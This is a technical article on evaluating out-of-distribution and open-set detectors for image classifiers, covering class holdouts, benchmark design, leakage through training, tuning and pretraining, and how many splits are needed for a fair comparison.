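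A similar problem occurred in X-ray images of baggage. GANomaly's AUROC was 74.7% on guns and 66.2% on gun parts, but only 52.0% on knives, the one category where two older detectors beat it. Akcay and colleagues attribute the low score on knives to their simple shape.

### Which photographs are hard

MSP uses a classifier's confidence instead of reconstruction, so it has no particular reason to fail on simple shapes. Its results still vary widely with the class left out. Ahmed and Courville held out each CIFAR-10 class in turn and measured average precision, where guessing scores about 10%. They then repeated the test with a network also trained to tell which way up a rotated image was. The last column gives closed-set accuracy without the rotation task.

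| Held-out class | MSP | MSP, with rotation task | Accuracy on the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 49.1% | 50.4% | 95.9% |
| Bird | 46.6% | 51.5% | 95.9% |
| Airplane | 43.3% | 46.9% | 96.0% |
| Frog | 40.9% | 52.4% | 95.7% |
| Cat | 38.1% | 53.1% | 97.1% |
| Horse | 36.2% | 39.9% | 95.6% |
| Ship | 28.4% | 29.4% | 95.7% |
| Truck | 27.2% | 29.2% | 96.0% |
| Dog | 25.4% | 32.1% | 96.6% |
| Automobile | 14.1% | 17.4% | 95.8% |
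| Average | 34.9% | 40.2% | 96.0% |

The gap between deer and automobiles is 35 points, while the rotation task raises the average by about five points and replacing MSP with ODIN, a refinement of MSP, raises it by less than two. The same detector would look very different in a paper that held out only deer and in one that held out only automobiles.

The ranking of classes by difficulty is partly stable across datasets. Ahmed and Courville ran the same test on STL-10, a set of larger photographs that shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. The average fell to 21.1%, but cars were again the hardest class, at 14.5%. The rank correlation between the two datasets over the nine shared classes was 0.68.

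One obvious reason a held-out class may be hard to detect is that it looks like a known class. Akcay and colleagues found lower scores on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, and point to the resemblance between planes and birds, cats and dogs, horses and deer, and cars and trucks. A classifier trained without cars may label a car as a truck with high confidence.

Similarity to a known class explains only part of the table. Deer are the easiest class for MSP even though horses are among the known classes. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Liznerski and colleagues, deer were the hardest class for a binary classifier trained with outliers. Difficulty also depends on which class in a pair is left out, since trucks are much easier to detect when only cars are known than cars are when only trucks are known.

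A class can be hard to detect when held out even if a classifier trained on it has no unusual trouble recognizing it. Removing cats raises accuracy on the other nine classes to 97.1%, the highest in the table, presumably because the classifier can no longer mistake dogs for cats. Removing automobiles leaves accuracy slightly below average, so a classifier trained on automobiles seems to have no unusual trouble with them. It learns to tell them from trucks when both classes are labeled, but may never learn the difference without the label "automobile".

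### Features that the labels never required

In a hypothetical example from Ahmed and Courville, only one animal in the training data has fur, so a classifier can recognise it by its texture and ignore its shape. The classifier will do well on the test set but will mistake a new furry animal for the one it was trained on. Ahmed and Courville added the rotation task to encourage the network to learn more about shape. The gain was 15 points for cats but only about one point each for deer and ships, so the extra task evidently supplies features that help with some missing classes and not others.

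The same idea can be stated precisely for a simple classifier, which responds only to the directions in which the centres of its known classes differ. These directions make up the semantic difference space. Long and colleagues tested this with artificial data in which each input is four numbers. Inputs from the four known classes are scattered around the points (2, 2, 2, 2), (2, −2, 2, 2), (−2, 2, 2, 2) and (−2, −2, 2, 2). These centres differ only in their first two numbers, so the last two lie outside the semantic difference space.

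The researchers then placed an unknown class at various points and measured how well three detectors could distinguish it from the first known class. They rotated all the data first so that the classifier could not identify which numbers were which.

| Centre of the unknown class | Distance to the nearest known centre | MSP | Energy | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 0 | 51.6% | 49.8% | 49.5% |
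| (2, 2, −2, −2) | 5.7 | 50.5% | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| (0, 2, 2, 2) | 2.0 | 78.4% | 75.2% | 73.8% |
| (0, 2, −2, −2) | 6.0 | 79.5% | 73.7% | 74.2% |

The unknown class in the second row is far from every known class, but the detectors do no better than chance. The class in the third row is much closer but easier to detect, because it lies halfway between two known classes in a direction that the classifier uses. The classifier splits its probability between them, so its confidence falls.

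This suggests that an unknown class resembling only one known class will probably get a confident wrong label, while one resembling several will leave the classifier unsure. Cars may be an example of the first, since only trucks closely resemble them, and deer an example of the second, though Ahmed and Courville did not test this. Likewise, a 9 that looks only like a 4 would be harder for MSP to catch than a 9 that could be a 4 or a 7.

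With images of objects, whether a new class can be detected at all can depend on the labels used in training. Long and colleagues trained one network to name 300 kinds of object and another to name the style of the same images, such as painting or photograph. On objects that neither network had seen, in familiar styles, MSP scored 75.1% with the first network and 51.4% with the second. All 15 detectors stayed close to 50% with the style network, which had never been trained to tell objects apart.

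Fine-grained labels are useful even for detecting coarse differences. The dog-breed experiment in the same paper also included a test with 20 classes of things that are not dogs. On these, Energy had an AUROC of 97.8% with the network that had learned each breed separately, but only 80.7% with the one that had learned "dog" as one class among 100, even though the second network had seen many more kinds of thing. Long and colleagues suggest that images with no breed features are easy to separate from dogs, and that this also explains why detectors do so well on far-OOD tests.

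These results concern detectors that use a classifier. GANomaly and the autoencoders train without digit labels, so their poor results on the 9 must have another cause. For example, a 9 may be easy to rebuild from strokes in the training digits.

### The test or the detector

Long and colleagues conclude that the choice of test affects the result more than the choice of method. They compared ten detectors on a single network trained on ImageNet-1K. The table gives AUROCs for five of the detectors on five sets of unknown images. The averages include all ten. SCALE rescales the network's activations before computing the energy score.

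| Detector | Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | NINCO | OpenImage-O | Textures | iNaturalist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 72.1% | 80.2% | 84.8% | 82.5% | 88.3% | 81.6% |
| KNN | 63.8% | 80.0% | 85.9% | 96.0% | 83.8% | 81.9% |
| GradNorm | 72.8% | 73.6% | 84.9% | 92.3% | 93.9% | 83.5% |
| Energy | 72.4% | 79.5% | 89.2% | 88.7% | 90.6% | 84.1% |
| SCALE | 77.2% | 85.2% | 93.8% | 97.5% | 97.9% | 90.3% |
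| Average of all ten | 71.1% | 79.7% | 88.2% | 91.2% | 91.3% | 84.3% |

The averages differ by about 20 points between tests and by about nine between detectors. That supports the conclusion, but the detector still matters, as SCALE had the highest score on all five sets. Other rankings changed between sets. For example, KNN was the worst of the ten detectors on the hard set of the Semantic Shift Benchmark but the third-best on Textures.

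A low score can mean that the network has not learned the relevant difference, or that it has but the detector doesn't use it. To find out which, Long and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, on the network's features. The probe's training data included half of the unknown images, labelled as unknown, so it can't serve as a detector, but its score indicates how much information the features contain. On the hard set of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, the probe reached an AUROC of 96.8%, nearly 20 points above the best detector, and they took this gap to mean that detectors could be improved.

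That reading may be too hopeful. Bitterwolf and colleagues found a known class in about 42% of the images in this set. If a probe couldn't tell those images from known ones but separated all the others perfectly, its AUROC would be about 79%. A probe that reaches 96.8% must be using some other difference between the two sets. That difference could be in which object is the main one in a picture, or in how the images were collected, which no detector should rely on.

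### Choosing classes to control the difficulty

Since the held-out class affects the result so much, several groups have tried to choose classes of known difficulty instead of picking them at random. Their methods differ mainly in how they measure similarity between classes.

The Semantic Shift Benchmark of Vaze and colleagues chooses the unseen classes by how close they are in meaning to the known ones. For ImageNet, it ranks candidate classes by their distance from the known ones in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree from general to specific. The 1,000 closest classes form the hard set, and 1,000 more distant ones form the easy set. The benchmark also covers finer distinctions, between kinds of bird, car and aircraft. For birds, it compares lists of attributes such as bill shape and feather colour.

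In tests by Wang and colleagues, MLS scored about five points lower on the hard ImageNet set than on the easy one, although both have the same openness. A tree of nouns is an imperfect guide to appearance, since two classes can be far apart in it and look alike.

Ahmed and Courville also started from ImageNet's tree, but they looked for groups of closely related classes. They took the twenty largest groups and favoured those that matched a practical use, such as identifying species. They then inspected the images. They rejected the beetles, for instance, because the labels "leaf beetle" and "ladybug" seemed to overlap.

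Even within such a group, difficulty varies widely. Among the fungi, MSP's average precision was 52.4% with stinkhorns held out and 25.4% with coral fungus held out. Among the spiders, it was 29.2% for the black widow and 13.0% for *Argiope aurantia*, a garden spider. Guessing gives 16.7%, so the classifier was generally more confident about this unfamiliar spider than about the familiar ones. A group chosen to be hard still needs a score for each class, because an average near 21% doesn't show that the detector did worse than guessing on one of them.

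Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2023), in *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet*, define three fixed tests that differ in how close the unknown classes are:

- In the first, the known classes are dog breeds and the unknown ones are not animals.
- In the second, the known classes are some of the hunting dogs and the unknown ones are other four-legged animals.
- In the third, both sides are a mix of animals, plants and objects.

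Each test also has a third group, the negative classes, which a model may use in training as examples to reject. In the second test, these are the remaining hunting dogs. Separating them from the unseen classes matters because a method can learn to reject the negative classes without learning to reject anything else. The researchers found that methods trained with negative classes worked well on those classes but did worse on unseen ones.

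*What Classifiers Know What They Don't?* (Belghazi and Lopez-Paz, 2021) presents the UIMNET benchmark, which groups ImageNet classes by the features that a trained neural network computes for them, then places similar classes on opposite sides of the split. Many unknown ("out-domain") classes therefore closely resemble a known ("in-domain") class. This grouping reflects visual similarity better than a tree of nouns does. But the network was trained on all the classes, including those the test treats as unknown, and a model that has never trained on the unknown classes may group them differently.

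All these designs give every model the same unknown classes. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, instead fit the test to the model. They start from a large pool of ImageNet-21K classes that are not among the 1,000 known ones, and proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on images from every class in the pool.
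2. Give each class a severity score, which is the model's average confidence on its images.
3. Sort the classes by severity.
4. Take groups of classes at regular steps along the list, from the easiest to the hardest for that model.

The result is a curve of detection scores at eleven levels of severity. The severity scores come from the model itself, so two models can have different unknown classes at the same level. The researchers provide a separate benchmark for each of the 525 models they tested.

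This changes what a comparison means. Suppose two models face the same pool of four unknown classes, with the AUROCs in this invented example.

| Unknown class | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 60% | 85% |
| Tram | 95% | 70% |
| Pear | 95% | 80% |
| Harp | 95% | 85% |
| Average | 86% | 80% |

If the highest level contains only the hardest class for each model, model A is tested on wolves and scores 60%, while model B is tested on trams and scores 70%. Model B looks better at that level, although model A is better on three of the four classes and on average. The comparison is still useful for measuring how badly each model does on its own hardest classes, but it doesn't show which model would detect more wolves or do better on any agreed list of classes.

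The same problem arises with two detectors on one model if each detector's own score determines the severity, because each is then tested on the classes that are hardest for it. To compare them on equal terms, a researcher can rank the classes once, with a score that belongs to neither detector, and use the same groups for both. Long and colleagues' earlier grading of images with CLIP works this way, since every detector is tested on the same 64 groups.

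*Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (Han, He and colleagues, 2025) divides the 92 classes of a plankton image collection into known, near and far classes, which gives two levels of difficulty, and compares 22 detectors. Plankton species are numerous and biologists keep discovering new ones, so a program that monitors seawater will encounter classes missing from its training data. ViM, which combines a network's features with its logits, did best, especially on the far classes. For finding new species, results on the near classes probably matter more, because a new species is likely to resemble some already catalogued.

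## What can make a comparison between detectors unfair?

A class holdout compares two detectors fairly only if the held-out class is equally new to both. Researchers can leave 9 out of the known digits and still expose a detector to it. They may train the detector on 9s as examples to reject, choose its settings by how well it catches 9s, or start from a network that learned to recognize 9s in earlier training. Each of these gives the detector information it would not have about an unforeseen digit. Even if neither detector has been exposed to 9s, one may score higher only because it uses a better-trained classifier.

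### Training on the unknown class

Ludwig is a toolkit that trains neural networks from a configuration file. Its *Open-Set Recognition* tutorial treats the MNIST digits 0 to 7 as known and 8 and 9 as unknown, and trains three classifiers. The baseline trains only on known digits. The other two also train on 500 images each of 8 and 9, relabelled as "background". The tutorial then measures how well each classifier detects 8s and 9s, and gives a typical AUROC of about 70% for the baseline and 90 to 95% for the other two.

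None of the three classifiers was trained on the test images, but all except the baseline were trained on other images of 8s and 9s. Much of the gap may therefore come from the 1,000 extra examples rather than from a better way of detecting unfamiliar digits.

One of the two uses the entropic open-set loss. For a known image, it is the usual penalty for giving the correct digit a low probability. For a background image, the loss is

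−(1/C) Σ꜀ log p꜀

where C is the number of known digits and p꜀ is the probability of digit c. The loss is lowest when every digit has the probability 1/C, which is 0.125 for eight digits. Training therefore pushes down the MSP of 8s and 9s, and MSP is the score that the test uses. According to the tutorial, the highest probability on these digits typically falls to between 0.25 and 0.35, from at least 0.70 in the baseline.

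The loss also works with other examples. According to Palechor and colleagues, *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018), the paper behind the tutorial, used handwritten letters in place of unknown digits. Using letters avoids the direct leak, but a handwritten g or q can look like a 9, so a researcher who holds out the 9 should probably drop those letters too.

### Known unknowns and unknown unknowns

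A "known unknown" belongs to a class that the detector was trained to reject, while an "unknown unknown" belongs to a class that first appears in the test. *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* (Günther, Cruz and colleagues, 2017) explains the difference with an airport camera that compares faces with a watch-list. Staff pass the camera regularly, so the system can learn to ignore them, which makes them known unknowns. Most passengers are unknown unknowns. In the Ludwig tutorial, the 8s and 9s are known unknowns for two classifiers and unknown unknowns for the baseline.

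Günther and colleagues tested this with photographs of 602 people to recognize, 1,070 known unknowns and 4,069 people who appeared only in the test. Linear discriminant analysis, which learns a projection that puts images of the same class close together, treated all the known unknowns as one extra class. The extreme value machine used them only to measure how far other faces lie from each of the 602 people.

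The two methods did about equally well on known unknowns. On unknown unknowns, the performance of discriminant analysis dropped sharply at thresholds that let few strangers pass as someone on the list, while that of the extreme value machine did not. At looser thresholds, discriminant analysis did better than the extreme value machine. Testing only on known unknowns would not have shown this difference.

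Palechor and colleagues found a similar drop on ImageNet, where the known unknowns are the negative classes described earlier. They trained one network on the known classes alone, one with an extra output for the negative classes, and one with the entropic open-set loss. The last two beat the first on negative classes but lost much of that advantage on unseen classes.

The table gives the share of known images that each network accepts and labels correctly when its threshold lets through 10% of the unknown images.

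| Training | Dogs known, non-animals unknown | Hunting dogs known, other four-legged animals unknown | Mixed classes on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes only | 54.9% | 44.3% | 54.0% |
| Extra output for negative classes | 51.9% | 33.9% | 54.3% |
| Entropic open-set loss | 66.7% | 47.6% | 56.8% |

The entropic loss had a large advantage only in the first test, where the unknown objects look nothing like dogs. Training with the extra output gave worse results than training without negative classes in two of the three tests, perhaps because of how the researchers weighted the classes.

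With digits, a researcher can keep the test class out of training by using three groups, for example 0 to 7 as known digits, 8 as the unknown digit the detector trains to reject, and 9 as the unknown digit for testing. Scoring the 8s and 9s separately, then swapping their roles, shows how much the detector's ability to reject a digit depends on having trained on it. Ordinary cross-validation can undo this separation by putting images of the same unknown class in both the training and the test data. Urrea-Castaño and colleagues prevent this by keeping each unknown class in a single fold.

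A detector trained with outliers should also be compared with one trained on the same outliers. If only one of them was trained on letters, the comparison measures the effect of that extra training data as well as the difference between the detectors.

### Tuning on the unknown class

Unknown images can also affect a detector through its settings. ODIN, the refinement of MSP mentioned earlier, has two. It divides the logits by a temperature T before applying softmax:

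pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

It also alters each image slightly to raise the classifier's confidence, and a second setting, ε, controls the size of the change.

The temperature T can change which of two images looks more familiar. Suppose image A has logits of 5, 3 and seven 0s, and image B has 6, 5.5 and seven 0s. At T = 1, the highest probability is 0.85 for A and 0.62 for B, so A looks more familiar. At T = 1,000, all the probabilities are close to 1/9, but B is slightly ahead, at 0.11164 to 0.11157. The high temperature gives the right order if A is an unknown 9 and B a known digit, and the low temperature does if B is the unknown one. A researcher who tunes T on the unknown test images can pick whichever temperature ranks them correctly.

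Ahmed and Courville criticise ODIN for needing both settings to be chosen again for each set of anomalies. They consider it unrealistic to assume that examples of the anomalies are available, so they fixed T at 1,000 and ε at 0.00005 throughout. ODIN still had a slightly higher average than MSP on the held-out CIFAR-10 classes, but it was slightly worse than MSP when automobiles or dogs were held out.

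Tuning a detector separately for each held-out class can make it look better than it is under any single setting. The figures in this invented example are AUROCs.

| Setting | 9 held out | 7 held out | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 79% | 81.5% |
| B | 81% | 82% | 81.5% |
| C | 78% | 85% | 81.5% |
| Best setting for each digit | 84% | 85% | 84.5% |

A competing detector with no settings and an average of 83% would score below the figure in the last row. But a user who doesn't know which digit will appear has to choose one setting in advance, and the competing detector would do better than all three settings.

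The length of training can also affect a comparison. The networks in the table of ImageNet tests trained for 120 epochs, or passes through the training data. Palechor and colleagues also tried stopping at the epoch with the best balance of high confidence on known classes and low confidence on negative ones. In the first test, this meant stopping the network trained only on known classes at epoch 20, which raised its result from 54.9% to 66.4%. The entropic loss reached 68.3%, so its lead shrank from about 12 points to 2. But in the second test, early stopping lowered the same network's result from 44.3% to 38.4%. Because negative classes help choose the stopping point, they can affect even a detector that never trains on them. A comparison should therefore choose the stopping point in the same way for every detector.

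### Tuning on one unknown class and testing on another

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, deal with this problem by using three datasets:

1. Train a model on the known dataset.
2. Use a second dataset as unknown data to choose the threshold and any other settings.
3. Test the detector on new images from the known dataset and on a third dataset that has played no part so far.
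4. Repeat with every suitable combination of datasets, and average the results.

Each test had equal numbers of known and unknown images, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. A binary classifier was trained to separate the known dataset from a second one. When it was tested on the same two datasets, its average accuracy across all 46 possible pairs was almost perfect. When the unknown images came from a third dataset, its accuracy averaged only 68% across 308 triplets.

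The more freely a method could adapt to the second dataset, the more its accuracy tended to be overestimated. ODIN was the best detector on larger images, but its average accuracy on them was below 80%. On MNIST, simple methods did well, and a threshold on an autoencoder's reconstruction error was nearly perfect.

Because Shafaei and colleagues measured accuracy and not AUROC, their test also shows whether a threshold chosen on one kind of unknown data works on another. It may not. An autoencoder might rebuild 8s badly and 1s very well, so a threshold set to catch 8s could let every 1 through. Shafaei and colleagues noticed that the error on unknown images can be too low as well as too high, and they flagged an image with error e when

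(e − μ)² > τ

Here μ is a central value and τ is a threshold, both chosen using the second dataset. If μ is near the usual error on known digits, the rule can flag a 1 that the autoencoder reconstructs unusually well.

The scheme also works for a class holdout. A researcher could train a model on digits 0 to 7, choose the settings that best detect 8s, and test on 9s. They could then reuse the trained model, choosing the settings on 9s and testing on 8s. Covering all 45 pairs of digits takes 45 training runs, compared with ten for leave-one-class-out, and gives 90 results, nine for each test digit. The results of the two designs aren't directly comparable, because the model here is trained on eight digits instead of nine.

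The unknown digit used for tuning should not look like the one used for testing. Shafaei and colleagues say that the second and third datasets should ideally have no similarity. If a researcher tunes on 4s and tests on 9s, the settings suit 9s almost as well as if they had been tuned on 9s. The test is also easier because 4 is no longer a known class that the model could confuse with 9. Listing the result for each pair of digits would reveal such cases.

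Some settings can be chosen without unknown images. Vaze and colleagues chose settings such as the strength of image distortions by closed-set accuracy on 20% of the known training images. They did this on one split and reused the settings on the others, where some of those known classes were unknown. This leaked some information about the unknown classes, but probably only a little.

A researcher can't use closed-set accuracy to choose ODIN's temperature, because dividing all the logits by the same number never changes the predicted label. The researcher can fix the temperature in advance instead, and set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flags 5% of known validation images.

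### Pretraining on the unknown class

Many researchers start from a network trained on a larger collection and then train it further on the known classes. Holding out a class removes it only from the second stage, so the network may have been trained on it in the first. Urrea-Castaño and colleagues used ImageNet pretraining, which is a particular problem for their TinyImageNet test because that dataset consists of 200 ImageNet classes in reduced size. The test was still hard, and with CIFAR-100 as the known data, the best detector caught only 46% of the TinyImageNet pictures at a 5% false positive rate. But we can't tell from these results how much lower the figure would have been without the pretraining.

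Vaze and colleagues point out the same advantage in one of their own results. They compared many kinds of network, using 1,000 ImageNet classes as the known data. A vision transformer detected unknown classes better than expected from its closed-set accuracy, but it had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which supplied those classes. Pretraining may not be the whole explanation, because another network, MLP-Mixer, had the same pretraining and the paper does not single it out as doing unusually well.

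Vaze and colleagues tested on kinds of bird, car and aircraft, and avoided the usual ImageNet pretraining because ImageNet's classes overlap with the test classes. They instead pretrained on Places, a collection of scene images, using a method that needs no labels. This pretraining didn't use the names of the unknown classes, but it may still have included pictures of them. Bitterwolf and colleagues found objects from ImageNet's known classes in about 60% of the Places images they inspected, so some of the unknown cars and birds may well appear in the background of a street or a park.

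The labels used in pretraining probably matter more than the pictures. In a 2026 experiment by Long and colleagues, a network that had learned 100 dog breeds as separate classes could detect new breeds, while one that had learned them all as "dog" could not. Similarly, pretraining a network on all ten labelled digits encourages it to learn what separates a 9 from a 4. Some of that knowledge is likely to remain after further training on only 0 to 8, which makes the 9 a poor substitute for a symbol that nobody has labelled.

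A researcher can retrain a small network without the 9, but can hardly do the same for CLIP, with its 400 million training pairs from the web. Almost any class in a public dataset will be somewhere in such a collection. For these models, "unknown" can have at least three meanings:

- The class was absent from all the training data, as in an MNIST holdout with a network trained from scratch.
- The class was absent from the labelled data for the task, though the network may have met it earlier.
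- The class is missing only from the list of names that the model may choose from at test time.

CLIP scored 92.2% when Liznerski and colleagues left out one CIFAR-10 class, but the class was unknown only in the third sense. CLIP's training data almost certainly included captioned pictures of deer. The score measures how well CLIP detects that a picture matches none of the nine names it was given, but it is weak evidence of how well CLIP would detect an animal that no one has ever photographed.

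The third sense can still matter to a user. If someone writes a letter in a box meant for a digit, the digit reader should flag it, whether or not the network has seen that letter before. For undiscovered species, or any other class that is new to everyone, only the first sense is suitable. Earlier exposure doesn't guarantee a good score. CLIP must have been trained on many digits from the web, yet it averaged only 59.0% on MNIST with one digit known.

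Two detectors that use the same pretrained network can be compared even if the unknown class was in the network's training data, but both scores may be too high, and one detector may benefit more than the other. A detector that measures distances between features may use more of what the network learned in pretraining than MSP does, because MSP uses only the probabilities of the known classes. If one detector uses a pretrained network and the other a network trained from scratch, the comparison is of little use for judging the detectors themselves.

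### A better detector or a better classifier?

MSP is computed from the classifier's output, so improving the classifier may also improve detection. Vaze and colleagues trained MSP and two versions of a specialised method on five standard tests, including MNIST with six digits known and four unknown. The correlation between closed-set accuracy and AUROC was 0.95.

They explain this partly by calibration. A well-calibrated classifier is right about 70% of the time on images to which it gives 70% confidence. More accurate classifiers may be better calibrated, so their low confidence would be a more reliable warning. This argument is plausible but not a proof, because calibration concerns images of known classes and doesn't guarantee low confidence on new ones.

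Vaze and colleagues then retrained several detectors with methods that improve ordinary classifiers, such as longer training and stronger distortions of the training images. The specialised method, ARPL+CS, learns a point for each known class to represent what lies outside that class, and trains with generated samples that stand in for unknown classes. The figures are AUROCs.

| Detector | MNIST, original | MNIST, retrained | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, retrained | TinyImageNet, original | TinyImageNet, retrained |
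|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 97.8% | 98.6% | 67.7% | 90.1% | 57.7% | 82.7% |
| Neal and colleagues | 98.8% | 98.5% | 69.9% | 87.2% | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| ARPL+CS | 99.7% | 99.2% | 91.0% | 93.9% | 78.2% | 82.5% |
| MLS | – | 99.3% | – | 93.6% | – | 83.0% |

The original MSP figures came from networks trained for only 30 epochs, according to the published code, while Vaze and colleagues trained for 600. Papers that copied the old figures were therefore comparing their detectors with an undertrained baseline. On TinyImageNet, ARPL+CS originally led MSP by 20.5 points but fell 0.2 points behind after retraining. On MNIST, Neal and colleagues' detector also lost its one-point lead over MSP.

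The table also separates the effect of training from the effect of the scoring rule. On TinyImageNet, better training raised MSP's result by 25 points, and replacing MSP with MLS, the largest logit, added only 0.3. On MNIST, the same two changes added 0.8 and 0.7 points. MLS can help because softmax discards the overall size of the logits. With two classes, logits of 10 and 8 give the same probabilities as logits of 3 and 1, but Vaze and colleagues found that known images tend to produce larger logits.

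### How much of the correlation comes from pooling?

The 0.95 correlation was calculated from pooled results on datasets of very different difficulty. Networks do well at both classification and detection on MNIST, and much worse at both on TinyImageNet. This difference alone can produce a high correlation, even if a more accurate network is no better at detection on any one dataset. In this invented example, the more accurate of two networks is always the worse detector.

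| Dataset | Network A, accuracy | Network A, AUROC | Network B, accuracy | Network B, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 97% | 97% | 99% |
| Medium | 90% | 88% | 88% | 90% |
| Hard | 70% | 68% | 68% | 70% |

The correlation is 0.99 across all six results but −1 within each dataset. A researcher choosing between two networks for one task needs the correlation within that task.

Vaze and colleagues also report correlations within single datasets:

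| What varied | Known data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | TinyImageNet | 0.93 |
| Kind of network | ImageNet, hard unknown classes | 0.88 |
| Kind of network | ImageNet, easy unknown classes | 0.63 |
| Networks of one family (ResNet) | ImageNet, hard and easy | 0.99 and 1.00 |

Pooling therefore doesn't fully explain the relationship, but the 0.95 overstates how well accuracy predicts detection when the networks are of different kinds. A correlation of 0.63 leaves about 60% of the variation in AUROC unexplained. The averages don't show exactly how much of the 0.95 comes from pooling.

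The 0.93 also needs careful interpretation, because most steps in that experiment added an improvement to the previous ones, so both measures rose together. Training for 200 epochs instead of 100, with a better learning-rate schedule, raised accuracy by 13.4 points and AUROC by 5.2. Label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than fully confident in the correct label, raised accuracy by only 1.7 points but AUROC by 4.6. Two networks with equal accuracy could therefore differ in detection because of how they were trained.

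Accuracy is an especially weak guide on MNIST, where nearly every network labels almost all the known digits correctly. Vaze and colleagues note that the trend is less clear at very high accuracy. Retraining even lowered the MNIST scores of both specialised methods slightly.

### When accuracy and detection part ways

Ahmed and Courville argue that higher accuracy isn't enough, because a classifier can gain accuracy from patterns that have little to do with what an object is. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with a random square of 16 by 16 pixels masked near the centre, then compared them with the ordinary networks and with networks that also learned to predict rotations. The figures are averages over the ten held-out classes.

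| Training | Closed-set accuracy | Average precision of MSP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.03% | 34.92% |
| With part of each image masked | 96.27% | 34.41% |
| With rotation task | 96.83% | 40.22% |

Masking raised accuracy by 0.24 points and lowered average precision by 0.51 points, but the drop is small compared with the variation between runs. Over three runs, the standard deviation was 0.41 points without masking and 0.74 with it. The experiment shows that a gain in accuracy need not bring a visible gain in detection. It doesn't establish that masking does harm, and the gain in accuracy is too small for the result to count much against a trend that Vaze and colleagues measured over a far wider range.

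Ahmed and Courville also found that the class with the highest closed-set accuracy is not necessarily the easiest to detect. Across the ten held-out CIFAR-10 classes, the correlation between accuracy and average precision, calculated from their results, is about −0.05. The same calculation for STL-10 gives 0.66, so ten classes are too few for a stable figure. These correlations compare different unknown classes, while those of Vaze and colleagues compare different networks, so both can be right. Ahmed and Courville also saw accuracy and average precision follow roughly similar curves during training.

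Other results also point to a looser connection between classifier accuracy and detection. Shafaei and colleagues found that MSP and ODIN worked better with VGG networks than with ResNets, although they describe ResNets as the better classifiers. But they measured the accuracies they list on the training images, so the ResNets may only have memorised those images better. The dog test of Palechor and colleagues is a clearer case. Early stopping lowered the baseline's closed-set accuracy from 67.8% to 66.7%, yet the share of known images the baseline accepted and labelled correctly, with 10% of unknown images let through, rose by more than 11 points.

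Researchers should report closed-set accuracy beside every detection score, but two networks with the same accuracy can still differ in ways that affect detection. Detectors such as MSP, MLS and Mahalanobis can all run on the same trained network, so differences between networks don't affect the comparison. A detector that needs its own training can't share a network with MSP, so the researcher should train the MSP network for as long, and tune it as carefully, as the detector's own.

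Sometimes a new method's contribution is better training, as with the rotation task. Someone choosing a complete digit reader should then compare the complete systems, including any gain in accuracy. Testing whether a new scoring rule is better, however, requires using the same trained network with each rule.

### What two detectors must share

Before comparing their scores, a researcher should check that both detectors have:

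- the same known and unknown classes, and the same test images;
- the same examples to reject during training, or none;
- the same data for choosing settings, with no images of the test's unknown classes, and a similar number of settings tried;
- the same pretraining data;
- the same trained network or, where a detector needs its own, equally thorough training and a reported closed-set accuracy;
- the same measure of detection.

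## How many splits are needed to say that one detector is better?

Even when two detectors share the same data, settings and network, one may score higher by chance. A test with one held-out digit can't rule this out, however many images it uses, because it includes only one unknown class.

### Thousands of images, one unknown class

Suppose a detector catches 800 of the 1,000 test images of the 9. The standard error, which is how much this rate typically varies between samples of this size, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is about 77.5% to 82.5%. If the researcher adds the 6,000 unused training images of the 9 and the detector catches the same share, the interval narrows to about 79% to 81%.

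Both intervals apply only to 9s, but the 9 stands in for symbols that nobody has foreseen. GANomaly did far better on the 2 than on the 9, so even a precise result for one digit is a poor guide to another. Each held-out class therefore counts as one result, so ten holdouts give ten results whether each digit has 1,000 test images or 7,000.

### What the error bars cover

A detector's score can vary for three reasons:

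| Source of variation | What differs in a repeat | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Images | The test images, from the same classes | Resample the test images |
| Training runs | The network's starting weights and the order of its training images | Retrain on the same classes with a new random seed |
| Classes | Which classes are unknown | Hold out other classes |

Published error bars often cover only the variation between training runs. Ahmed and Courville give MSP's average precision on CIFAR-10 as 34.92 ± 0.41, where 0.41 is the standard deviation over three trials. Each trial held out the same ten classes, so the 0.41 doesn't include variation between classes. The ten class scores have a standard deviation of 11 points. If we treat the ten classes as a sample of all the classes that might turn up, the standard error of the average is 11/√10, or about 3.5 points, which is more than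 eight times the published figure.

Extra training runs do little to reduce it. With C held-out classes and R runs for each, the standard error is roughly

√(s²_class / C + s²_run / (C × R))

where s_class is the standard deviation between classes and s_run the standard deviation between runs on the same class. (The formula leaves out the images, which matter little when there are many.) Here s_class is about 11 and s_run about 1. Training once per class instead of three times would raise the standard error only from 3.46 to 3.47 points, while halving it would take about 40 classes.

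Variation between training runs can still matter when the gap between two detectors is small. *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) trained two networks five times each on ImageNet and found that detection scores varied widely between runs. *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022) criticises earlier work on text for using a single trained model to choose the best detector, since the result may hold only for that model.

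How detectors rank also depends on how the network was trained. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) ranked 21 detectors on 56 models trained in different ways. SCALE had the best average rank, but it was only 5.15 (95% confidence interval 4.08 to 6.22), so on a typical model several other detectors did better than SCALE.

### Why five splits are a weak basis

Vaze and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.29 points for MSP and 1.04 for ARPL+CS across the usual five MNIST splits, each with six known digits and four unknown. The eleven earlier detectors they list for MNIST have AUROCs between 97.8% and 99.7%, a range of only 1.9 points.

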